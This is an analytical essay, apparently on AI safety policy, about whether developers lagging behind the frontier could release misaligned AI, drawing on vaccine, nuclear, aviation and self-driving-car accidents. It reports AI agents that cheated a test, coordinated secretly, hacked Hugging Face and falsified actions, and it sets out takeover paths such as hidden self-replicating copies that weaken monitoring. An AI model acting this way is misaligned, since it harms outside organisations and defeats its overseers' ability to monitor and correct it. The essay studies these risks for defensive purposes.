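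The lawsuits against Cutter had a longer effect. The jury cleared the company of negligence but held it liable because its vaccine had caused the disease it was supposed to prevent. The California District Court of Appeal upheld the verdict in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960). Offit blames this precedent for later lawsuits that drove companies out of the vaccine business. American Medical News (2006) counts 26 vaccine makers in 1957, 17 in 1980 and four large ones in 2004. However, most of the decline came after 1980, and mergers and low profits also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of it resulted from the Cutter case.

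### Two nuclear plants and one tsunami

*Onagawa* (Meshkati and Ryu, 2014) provides a cleaner comparison, between two nuclear plants struck by the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned Fukushima Daiichi, and Tohoku Electric owned Onagawa. The plants had similar reactors and the same regulator. Onagawa was 60 kilometres closer to the epicentre and was hit by a slightly higher tsunami, 14.3 metres against 13.1. It shut down safely, while Fukushima Daiichi flooded and suffered meltdowns.

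The most obvious difference was the height of the ground. In 1967 TEPCO lowered a 35-metre natural sea wall by 25 metres, which made equipment easier to move and construction cheaper. This put its reactor buildings 10 metres above the sea. Tohoku Electric built Onagawa at 14.7 metres, although its early surveys suggested that tsunamis in the region averaged about 3 metres. On these figures, Onagawa escaped flooding by only 40 centimetres. A somewhat larger wave could have flooded its site too, despite its owner's care.

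In 1967, TEPCO had the partial excuse of ignorance, since scientists then underestimated the danger. It had less excuse once the estimates rose. Japan's parliamentary inquiry found that the company lobbied and presented alternative studies to delay. The International Atomic Energy Agency, as quoted by the International Business Times, found that TEPCO took no interim precautions and that the regulator didn't require any. Saving money influenced the original design, but a utility of TEPCO's size could have afforded better protection, and by 2011 it lacked that protection mainly because it was unwilling to add it.

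The accident made large stretches of land uninhabitable, and the Carnegie Endowment (2012) expected the clean-up to take decades and perhaps cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the physical damage stayed within Japan, but the political consequences reached nuclear operators other than TEPCO. Germany decided to close its nuclear plants, and Japan shut down all its reactors and wrote new safety rules. According to Eco-Business' *Japanese nuclear plant survived tsunami, offers clues*, Tohoku Electric seemed to avoid the public anger at TEPCO. Even so, it didn't restart a reactor at Onagawa until late 2024.

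### Why flying is more dangerous in some countries

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures airline safety by the chance that a passenger boarding a flight will be killed. MIT News' *Study* reports that this risk fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Barnett and his co-author sorted countries into three groups by their safety records. In the first group, which includes the United States, the European Union and China, the risk in 2018–22 was about 1 in 80 million. In the third, it was 36.5 times as high, or about 1 in 2.2 million. That is slightly worse than the world average for 1998–2007, so the third group was about two decades behind the world average.

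Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since airlines everywhere fly similar aircraft and investigators publish many of their accident reports. Money must matter, but it can't be the only cause, because the second group, which includes India, Jordan and Brazil, matched the first group's death rate in those years. Death rates alone can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from poverty, weak regulation or indifference.

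Crashes are now so rare that a few can shift the statistics. A single crash in China in 2022 caused 123 of the 153 passenger deaths in the two safer groups. South Korea and India are both in the second group, but a Jeju Air crash in South Korea killed 179 people in December 2024, and an Air India crash in India killed 241 of the 242 on board in June 2025.

Operators in the third group were not always to blame for their accidents. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software that Boeing designed in the United States was a major cause of both crashes. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, even at airlines with excellent safety records.

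When one airline is at fault, careful competitors suffer much less. Passengers can book with another airline, and the European Union publishes a list of airlines that it bans from its airspace. The victims are mostly the careless airline's own passengers and crew.

### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber's design relied on a human operator to brake in an emergency, but the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone.

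Uber had removed several other protections. It turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In simulations, Volvo's braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

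The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, but no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of road tests. It knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them in under a year and fired nine, but it rarely checked the videos from inside its cars. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's braking available alongside its own system. It made these changes quickly, so it must already have had the money and most of the knowledge they required.

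In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. It had not correctly detected where she was, which reflected a gap in Cruise's knowledge. Cruise was also not candid about the crash. California suspended its permits, accusing it of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging, and in 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

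Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept its permits and expanded. It reports far fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Uber's single death is too little data to compare the two companies' rates. But in 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

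Toyota and Nvidia briefly stopped their road tests after Uber's crash, but careful companies otherwise lost little, and Waymo may have gained from its competitors' failures. Everyone could see whose car had been involved, so California was able to suspend one company without suspending the rest. The Surgeon General didn't feel able to do that with polio vaccine in 1955.

### A careful reputation can mislead

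Carelessness is easier to recognise after an accident. In 1986 few organisations had a better engineering reputation than NASA, which had landed people on the moon. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against flying in such cold weather because the rubber seals might not work. NASA managers objected to this advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

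NASA had the necessary knowledge and far more money than most operators of dangerous technology. A presidential commission found that pressure to keep to the launch schedule contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The type of booster seal that failed had been damaged on earlier flights, but those flights all returned safely, and managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while some engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights.

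In 1985, the year before the Challenger disaster, NASA might well have seemed the most trustworthy operator of a dangerous technology. An AI developer that has been careful so far can become less careful too, especially if it takes the absence of a disaster as evidence that its precautions are sufficient.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the whole American nuclear industry suffered. In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, says that about 100 planned plants were cancelled and that regulators issued no new licence for 32 years. Rising costs and weak demand for electricity had already led to cancellations, so the accident doesn't explain them all.

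Within the year, the operators founded INPO, a body that inspects their plants, trains their staff, studies accidents and helps plants that are struggling. Membership is voluntary in theory, but the blogger Devanney argues that INPO has real power over its members because federal law makes all the plants share the bill for a severe accident at any one of them. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Careful operators therefore had a financial reason to worry about careless ones and a way to pressure them.

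American plants did become safer and more reliable, but it's hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every operator joined and left no similar plants to compare. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits INPO as one of several causes, along with a strong regulator and the utilities' own safety culture. The Project on Government Oversight had earlier criticized the regulator in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), complaining that some high-priority safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years.

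Peer inspection has had mixed results. In the late 1980s, after operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were caught sleeping on duty, harsh criticism from INPO helped to force out the owner's top managers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid, despite years of INPO inspections. TEPCO's membership of a similar international body, founded after the Chernobyl disaster, didn't prevent the Fukushima accident. Peer inspection seems to work best against faults that experienced colleagues recognise and that embarrass the owner, and less well when the whole industry underestimates a danger.

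### How well do these cases fit AI?

The harm in these cases had limits. A wrecked aircraft can't cause another crash, and radioactive contamination doesn't copy itself. The virus in Cutter's vaccine did spread, but it caused few known cases outside the families of vaccinated people. Cutter could also recall its unused vaccine, whereas a developer can't recall a misaligned system that has copied itself to computers outside the developer's control.

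The 1977 influenza outbreak may be a better comparison for an AI system that spreads. An H1N1 strain that had vanished two decades earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union, then spread around the world, including to countries with excellent laboratories. It closely resembled strains from about 1950, and Dhawan and colleagues attribute its return to an accidental release during laboratory work, possibly on a vaccine. The illness was mild for most people because of the virus itself and existing immunity, rather than anything the laboratory did.

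People could also recognise most of these failures quickly. Cutter recalled its vaccine after only six reported cases, partly because paralysis tended to begin in the injected arm or leg. When a failure stays hidden, careful operators can't learn from it. After anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat, and Dhawan and colleagues note that the government took 13 years to admit the truth. A misaligned AI system might hide its own failure by behaving well whenever it recognised a test, and might deceive even its developer.

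AI failures should in one respect be easier to learn from than accidents like Challenger. Investigators couldn't launch the shuttle again, but a developer can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail of the situation and read the logs. This works only if the model behaves the same way under investigation as it did before, and if a careless developer allows an investigation.

Airlines took half a century, and learned from many crashes, to reduce the risk per boarding about 39-fold. AI developers may also have time to learn from small accidents, and if so, making rules after each failure could work for them too. But if nobody can contain the first serious failure, the precautions have to come before it. Vaccine regulators and nuclear operators usually tightened the rules for everyone only after somebody's carelessness or bad luck had shown where the danger was.

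## What could a misaligned system built by a laggard do?

Several things must go wrong before a misaligned system endangers anyone outside the organization that built it. A laggard must train a capable system with unintended goals, miss or ignore the signs of those goals, and give the system access to computers, money or people. The system must then use that access to gain something its developer can't easily take back. The sequence can stop at any step, and the harm depends mostly on how far it gets.

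### From training to independence

A developer can take the early steps toward a misaligned system without being unusually reckless. If it rewards an agent for passing tests, the agent may come to aim for a pass by any means. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cheated and broke its instructions. Anyone can download the model's weights and run it, so Z.ai could no longer withdraw it by the time these results came out. Leading developers' models cheat too, so the tests don't show that a laggard's model is worse.

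Z.ai does seem to have skipped refusal training, a cheaper kind of safety work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The developer of an open-weight model has little reason to do refusal training well when users can easily undo it. The researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor, and they tested for misuse rather than misalignment. Still, weak refusals make it harder to believe that a developer has done the more expensive work that customers can't see.

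Developers willingly give agents access to computers, because an agent without it is not worth much to customers. What the agent does with that access depends on its goals and abilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a capable agent that plans ahead would by default have a reason to gain power, since power helps with almost any objective. With money, the agent could buy computing to run more copies of itself. Copies on other people's machines would survive if the developer shut down the original. The agent could also get help from other AI agents, or from people it has paid or deceived.

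Carlsmith points out that a power-seeking system, unlike a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, would work against the people trying to stop it, perhaps with more skill than they have.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents went through several of these steps in less than a week. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. The test's designers didn't intend it, but an estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way.

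The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

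The agents seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the code for any task. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face that would help them fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

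Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research. Of 533 agents on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

OpenAI didn't know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). There had been earlier signs. Several researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and impersonated its administrator. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki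 for months before the public did.

Hugging Face wasn't running the test and had no say in how OpenAI trained or monitored its models. The agents also broke into and used computing rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and that customer had no say either. A system can therefore harm organisations that never bought it, however carefully they choose their own AI.

The break-in suggests that a laggard could miss such an attack, since OpenAI missed it despite having far more money and safety staff than most laggards. Customers couldn't have reported it either, because about 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype, not intended for release. The break-in is not evidence that laggards build worse systems, because OpenAI was a leader.

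Some details are uncertain. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Agents had falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although the investigators found only small and obvious tests of this technique. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that OpenAI has called METR's figure for the number of agents involved accurate, so that figure seems reliable.

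### Accident, persistence or takeover

In a contained accident, a misaligned system does damage and people then shut it down. The attack on Hugging Face ended this way. Many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, Hugging Face cut off their access the next day, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model, though agents continued compromising more of OpenAI's own systems until about 19 July. To cause this kind of accident, a system needs enough skill to break into a company or misuse access it already has, but it doesn't have to hide for long or survive being switched off. The damage could still be severe if the target were a hospital or a power grid.

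To stay rogue for long, a misaligned system would have to keep running while people tried to remove it. It might hide inside its developer's data centres, or run on computers elsewhere that it has rented or hacked. It would have to pay for computing or steal it, and replace the copies it loses.

Suppose a hidden copy runs for an average of 30 days before somebody finds it and takes 40 days to set up another. Each copy then leaves an average of 0.75 successors, and after five generations about a quarter of the original number remain. If setting up another takes only 20 days, each copy leaves 1.5 successors, and after five generations there are nearly eight times as many copies as at the start. Defenders could reduce this to 0.75 successors by finding copies within an average of 15 days. So a system less capable than its pursuers could persist for years if it spread quickly enough, without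 coming close to controlling a government.

A misaligned system can persist more easily if the laggard releases its weights. A closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could run elsewhere, and its developer can guard them. If the weights are already public, the system doesn't need to steal them, and no one can delete every copy. But defenders can also study public weights to learn how the system behaves.

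A takeover means that people permanently lose the ability to control what AI systems do. To take over, a misaligned system would need to be better than the best humans at several activities that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking or persuasion, or already hold a position that let it control weapons or essential services. It would also have to defeat everyone who resisted, including other developers' AI. A takeover therefore depends on how capable the system is compared with others at the time, whereas an accident can happen at any company whose defences are too weak.

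### How soon would a laggard catch up?

There is no agreed list of laggards. The best evidence of how far they trail the leader comes from comparing open-weight models with the best closed models. These figures measure only how soon another developer, careful or not, reaches the leader's level.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag behind the first publicly available closed model to match or beat its score on an index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

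Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If one appeared every four months, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would average about 124 days. That is close to the four-month average that the research group Epoch AI found for 2026 with its own index of general capability.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more than most skills for escaping a developer's control. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that focuses on cybersecurity. The top open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's closed models GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). This put it six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only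 a few tests.

The true gap is probably larger, because neither method counts models that companies keep entirely to themselves, such as the prototype behind most of the July attack. (Epoch's comparison does include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected cyber defenders.) As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, if a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and the laggard releases its own immediately, a measured gap of three months is really six. If the laggard also delays its release, only the difference between the two delays should be added to the measured gap.

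Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of lagging models. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, the kind that the closed models handled best.

A few months is little time for everyone else to prepare, but when a laggard's system arrives, the leaders will probably have something better.

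### What would have to be true for a takeover?

Carlsmith divides the case for an AI takeover by 2070 into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. He wrote about AI developers in general, but his premises also apply to a world in which only careful developers align their systems:

| Carlsmith's premise | If only careful developers align their systems |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | A laggard can do this some months after the leader |
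| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | The laggard has them too |
| 3. AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to deploy | Even a small extra cost is enough if the laggard won't pay it |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than about $1 trillion of damage | More likely at a developer that does few audits and little monitoring |
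| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | The laggard's system also faces more capable aligned systems |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | Unchanged |

In 2021, Carlsmith gave each of the six premises a rough probability and estimated about a 5% chance that all six are true. A year later he raised this to more than 10%. He calls the estimate highly unstable, and small changes to each premise's probability can change it a lot. For example, raising six probabilities from 61% to 68% each increases their product from about 5% to about 10%.

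The fifth premise is the weakest when a laggard builds the system. A trillion dollars of damage would be a historic disaster, but it would leave most governments, armies and companies in place. To gain permanent control, the system would then have to defeat all of them while the leaders had better AI, though it is unclear whether that AI could stop it.

The premise could still hold if a laggard that skips safety work overtakes the leader, or if some forms of attack are much easier than defence. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could help invent new biological weapons, and a system wouldn't need to be the most capable in the world to threaten people with one.

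Misaligned systems might also cooperate with each other, and Carlsmith's fifth premise is about their combined power. The July agents readily cooperated with agents they had never been told about. But almost all of the agents involved were copies of one model, and the rest came from the same developer, so their cooperation is weak evidence that a laggard's system could recruit a leader's.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is more worried about a takeover that begins inside an AI company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt to her more than halfway to a full takeover. She thinks that after another jump of that size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside their own developer. The group could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more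 capable models. As staff handed more work to AI, the group could gain control of the company, at a time when governments and militaries might depend on the company's systems.

"More than halfway" is only an impression, and the July agents were trying to get a better score, not to take control of OpenAI. Moody objects that the word "rogue" makes software sound human and obscures more important issues. But an agent could cause the harm Cotra describes without human motives, as long as it had a goal that a hidden group of copies would serve.

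In late August 2026, Cotra expected frontier agents to be able to set up such a group by about the end of February 2027. If laggards stay three to seven months behind, their agents could reach that point between about late May and late September 2027. These dates depend on one researcher's forecast and on a lag that may change. The later steps are harder at a laggard, because its next models are less capable and fewer governments are likely to rely on them.

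Outside evaluators have begun to check the leading developers for this danger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of rogue deployments, meaning AI agents that run without their developer's permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A laggard that avoids safety work has little reason to join a similar assessment.

### When the laggard is a state

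A state's misaligned system might control weapons from the day the military deploys it, whereas a company's would have to acquire weapons, or influence over people who have them. The state's system could therefore do great harm without copying itself, earning money or hiding, and without being better than humans at anything except its assigned job.

Secrecy makes a state laggard harder to assess. Neither Raschka nor Epoch can score a classified model, so other countries might not know that it exists, let alone how far behind it is.

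The law also gives a state's system protections that a company's lacks. A court can order a company to shut down its servers, and a cloud provider can close its account. No foreign court can enforce a shutdown order against an army, and another country that disabled a military data centre by force might start a war.

Even a contained accident could lead to war. Suppose the 700 agents had belonged to an army and broken into a rival's military network. The rival would probably have taken it for a deliberate attack, and saying that the agents had acted against orders would have sounded like an excuse. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

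States have some advantages in containing their own systems. Militaries keep many of their networks separate from the internet, which makes it harder for an agent to copy itself elsewhere, and a commander can cut the power without asking customers or investors. Cutting the power helps only if the commander notices something wrong and is willing to lose the system, which is hardest in the middle of a war.

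## Could aligned AI systems protect the world from misaligned ones?

If a laggard can't or won't switch off its misaligned system, other people have to stop the system, and they would probably need AI to do so. Their chances depend partly on how many aligned systems they have, how freely they may use them, and the offence-defence balance, which is how much effort defenders need to cancel a given effort by attackers.

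### Safety in numbers

In Karnofsky's hopeful scenario, aligning a system of roughly human ability is easy, so most developers do it and aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones. People could then use the aligned systems to research alignment, repair software and look for dangerous projects. This might lead to an alignment method so easy that everybody used it, or to a demonstration of danger so clear that governments imposed monitoring. Or AI might become so good at fixing security holes that people could contain even very capable systems. Each of these outcomes would make misaligned systems rarer, and so easier to suppress.

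He claims only that humanity has a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stops growing and discovers nothing surprising. He considers three objections: AI may outgrow its supervisors too quickly, human-level ability may nearly always come with ambitious goals of its own, or attack may be so much easier than defence that greater numbers don't help. He rates each as less than 50% likely. But if each had a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was right would be 78%.

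The argument also depends on careful developers having most of the world's computing power. That is more likely if alignment takes few resources, but a lagging developer with many chips could still build a large number of misaligned systems.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a reason numbers should matter. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a similar one to gain about as much influence. He means flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which is useful for almost any goal.

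Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people can divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with the same share as the AI, so people should keep about 99% of the total. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. The groups don't have to spy on the AI to copy its strategy, because if building robot factories is a good way to gain influence, an aligned system can work that out for itself.

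Wei Dai objected in the comments on the essay that an AI that defers to people will also defer to their mistakes. Suppose an aligned system recommends buying land beside power stations because computing will be scarce there in five years. If its owner doesn't follow the reasoning and refuses, a misaligned system can buy the land instead. Christiano answered that the owner's instructions could be much broader, such as to make money and keep the owner in control of it. The AI would learn what resources are worth from an even smarter AI, which would know whatever misaligned systems know.

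Dai suspected that Christiano was assuming narrow instructions when arguing that the system was safe, and broad ones when arguing that it could compete. They didn't settle the underlying question of whether an AI can act on judgements its user can't follow and still be under the user's control.

Christiano himself pointed out another weakness, which is that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This matters a great deal when there are laggards. A laggard's customers would be doing this every time they gave its agents access to their accounts, and the 99% would shrink without any conflict.

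### Why defenders might lose anyway

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that good AI systems would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust even a good AI with enough power to stop the bad ones. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options are drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on a friendly AI that no longer accepts correction from people. He thinks responsible developers would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively.

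The law alone would limit what careful developers could do to stop a misaligned system. If another company's AI had noticed OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, it could have warned Hugging Face, but it couldn't lawfully have broken into OpenAI's computers to stop the attack. Police can go further, but mostly within their own country, and a misaligned system could use stolen money and hacked servers in many countries at once. An army that acts abroad risks starting a war.

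Obeying the law also has advantages. A lawful defender can openly rent data centres, hire people and ask the authorities for help, while a system in hiding has to avoid attention. Governments could give defenders more freedom in an emergency, although they might do so too late.

In a reply to Byrnes, Karnofsky disagrees with two premises he sees in Byrnes's argument. The first is that alignment is very expensive, which would leave few good systems to defend anyone. The second is that there are fairly simple ways to cause mass destruction that only extreme measures could stop. Karnofsky sees little sign of the second in history. Capable people occasionally want widespread destruction, even if they would suffer greatly themselves, but they haven't managed it. He adds that a badly outnumbered AI has less reason to attack if it expects to lose.

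The historical evidence is only partly reassuring, because none of those people had an AI that could do new science. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how a system might get around network defences. It could hide, build self-reproducing factories, perhaps underground, and use them to become more intelligent until it found a weapon that worked. Christiano's reasoning implies that defenders with far more resources should find the same weapon sooner. That helps only if they can also find a defence against it or are willing to strike first.

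*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* makes the same point about nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules). If defences were as easy to build as weapons, nobody would need to strike first. But a superintelligent attacker would then choose some other weapon. Defenders therefore can't rely on being strong on average, because the attacker may choose the one area where they are weak.

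### What six months of growth buys

Defenders gain something when a developer lags behind, because the world adds chips in the meantime. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates for Epoch AI that the capacity to run AI agents is growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, it grows about 2.1-fold in six months, which is roughly the time by which the best open-weight model trails the leaders in cybersecurity.

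Suppose a laggard's system can attack with 10,000 copies of itself, and that defenders could have matched them with 10,000 agents if the system had arrived at the same time as the leader's. Suppose also that the number of defending agents grows with world capacity, while the number of attacking copies stays the same.

| Laggard's delay | Defending agents | Attackers stopped if defence costs the same as attack | Attackers stopped if defence costs five times as much |
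|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | All 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 months | 14,600 | All 10,000 | 2,900 |
| 6 months | 21,400 | All 10,000 | 4,300 |
| 12 months | 46,000 | All 10,000 | 9,200 |

If defence takes the same resources as attack, a six-month delay turns an even match into an advantage of about two to one for the defenders. If defence takes five times the resources, the same delay leaves 5,700 attackers unopposed, and the defenders need nearly 13 months to draw level. They would need about 20 months if their numbers grew only as fast as raw computing power, which Li estimates grows 2.6-fold a year.

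Each side's starting share of computing power can matter more than the delay. Suppose instead that the careful side had 90% of the world's computing power. It would have nine times as much as the other side, so it could win without any delay even if defence required five times as much computing power as attack. But it would have to put about 56% of its computing power into defence. If it kept most of its chips for customers and used only 10% for defence, it would have slightly less computing power than the other side, even before counting the extra that defence requires.

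The 4.6 figure covers the whole world, including laggards. If the laggard's capacity grew just as fast, the delay would give defenders no advantage in numbers. Josh You also finds, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023, so a past growth rate may not last.

A count of agents also leaves out how capable they are. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that two years' production of AI hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models, or billions using cheaper ones. After six months, defenders should have better models as well as more copies, and the better models may help more than the extra copies. But an attacker can steal computing power, and some preparations, such as replacing a hospital's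 old equipment, take time however many agents work on them.

### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, defenders can repair their software before anyone attacks it, and AI is already helping them find the flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious security flaws in June 2026. That was 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview.

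Each repair can also show an attacker the flaw it fixes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied repairs to the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users. It worked out how to exploit the flaws and broke into six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A laggard's system may therefore not need to find new flaws itself if the leaders' AI finds them first. Protection then depends on how quickly people install the repairs. A browser can update itself within days, but a computer that controls a factory may go years without an update.

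There is little sign so far that ordinary people are worse off. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But reports of AI-assisted attacks are increasing. The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 for 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 80 for all of 2025. The database counts only published reports, so some of the increase may come from closer attention.

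This is weak evidence about misaligned systems, because in most of the reported attacks AI only assisted a human. Still, aligned systems could probably help most in cybersecurity, because they can find and fix many flaws before a laggard's system exists.

### Biology

Biology looks much worse for defenders. An attacker needs one pathogen that works, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people. AI can speed up the design, but human trials and factories still take time. Suppose ten people are infected at first and the number doubles every five days. About 10,000 people would be infected after 50 days and 10 million after 100. A vaccine that took 100 days would arrive too late to prevent those infections, even if an AI had designed it on the first day.

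The strategy-stealing assumption also fails here. A pathogen can harm people but not an AI, so people can't respond to one by releasing their own. They might threaten to destroy the computers the AI runs on, but that might not deter an AI with hidden copies.

The most useful biological defences have to be ready before an outbreak, and several don't require better AI than the attacker's. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious orders, and governments can test sewage for new pathogens and stockpile masks. Karnofsky adds that if aligned systems greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, a fairly small number of surviving people could be enough to stop the misaligned ones. That would prevent a permanent takeover, but an attack that left so few survivors would still be one of the worst disasters in history.

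### Persuasion

A misaligned system could also get what it wants by deceiving people. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), American adults correctly identify AI-generated images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is 54%, close to guessing.

People who fail to recognise a fake image may still not believe what it is meant to prove, but they can't protect themselves just by looking more carefully. They would need help, for example from cameras that digitally sign each picture or from an AI that checks where a message came from.

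An honest defender is at a disadvantage here, because an attacker can tell each person a different lie. The attacker may need to convince only one engineer with access to a model's weights. Aligned systems can warn the engineer, but the warning works only if the engineer trusts them more than the attacker. Widespread deception could also worsen Byrnes's problem of trust when defenders most need people to listen. If it made people distrust all AI, they would ignore the warnings as well as the lies.

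### Can defenders pick up bad behaviour?

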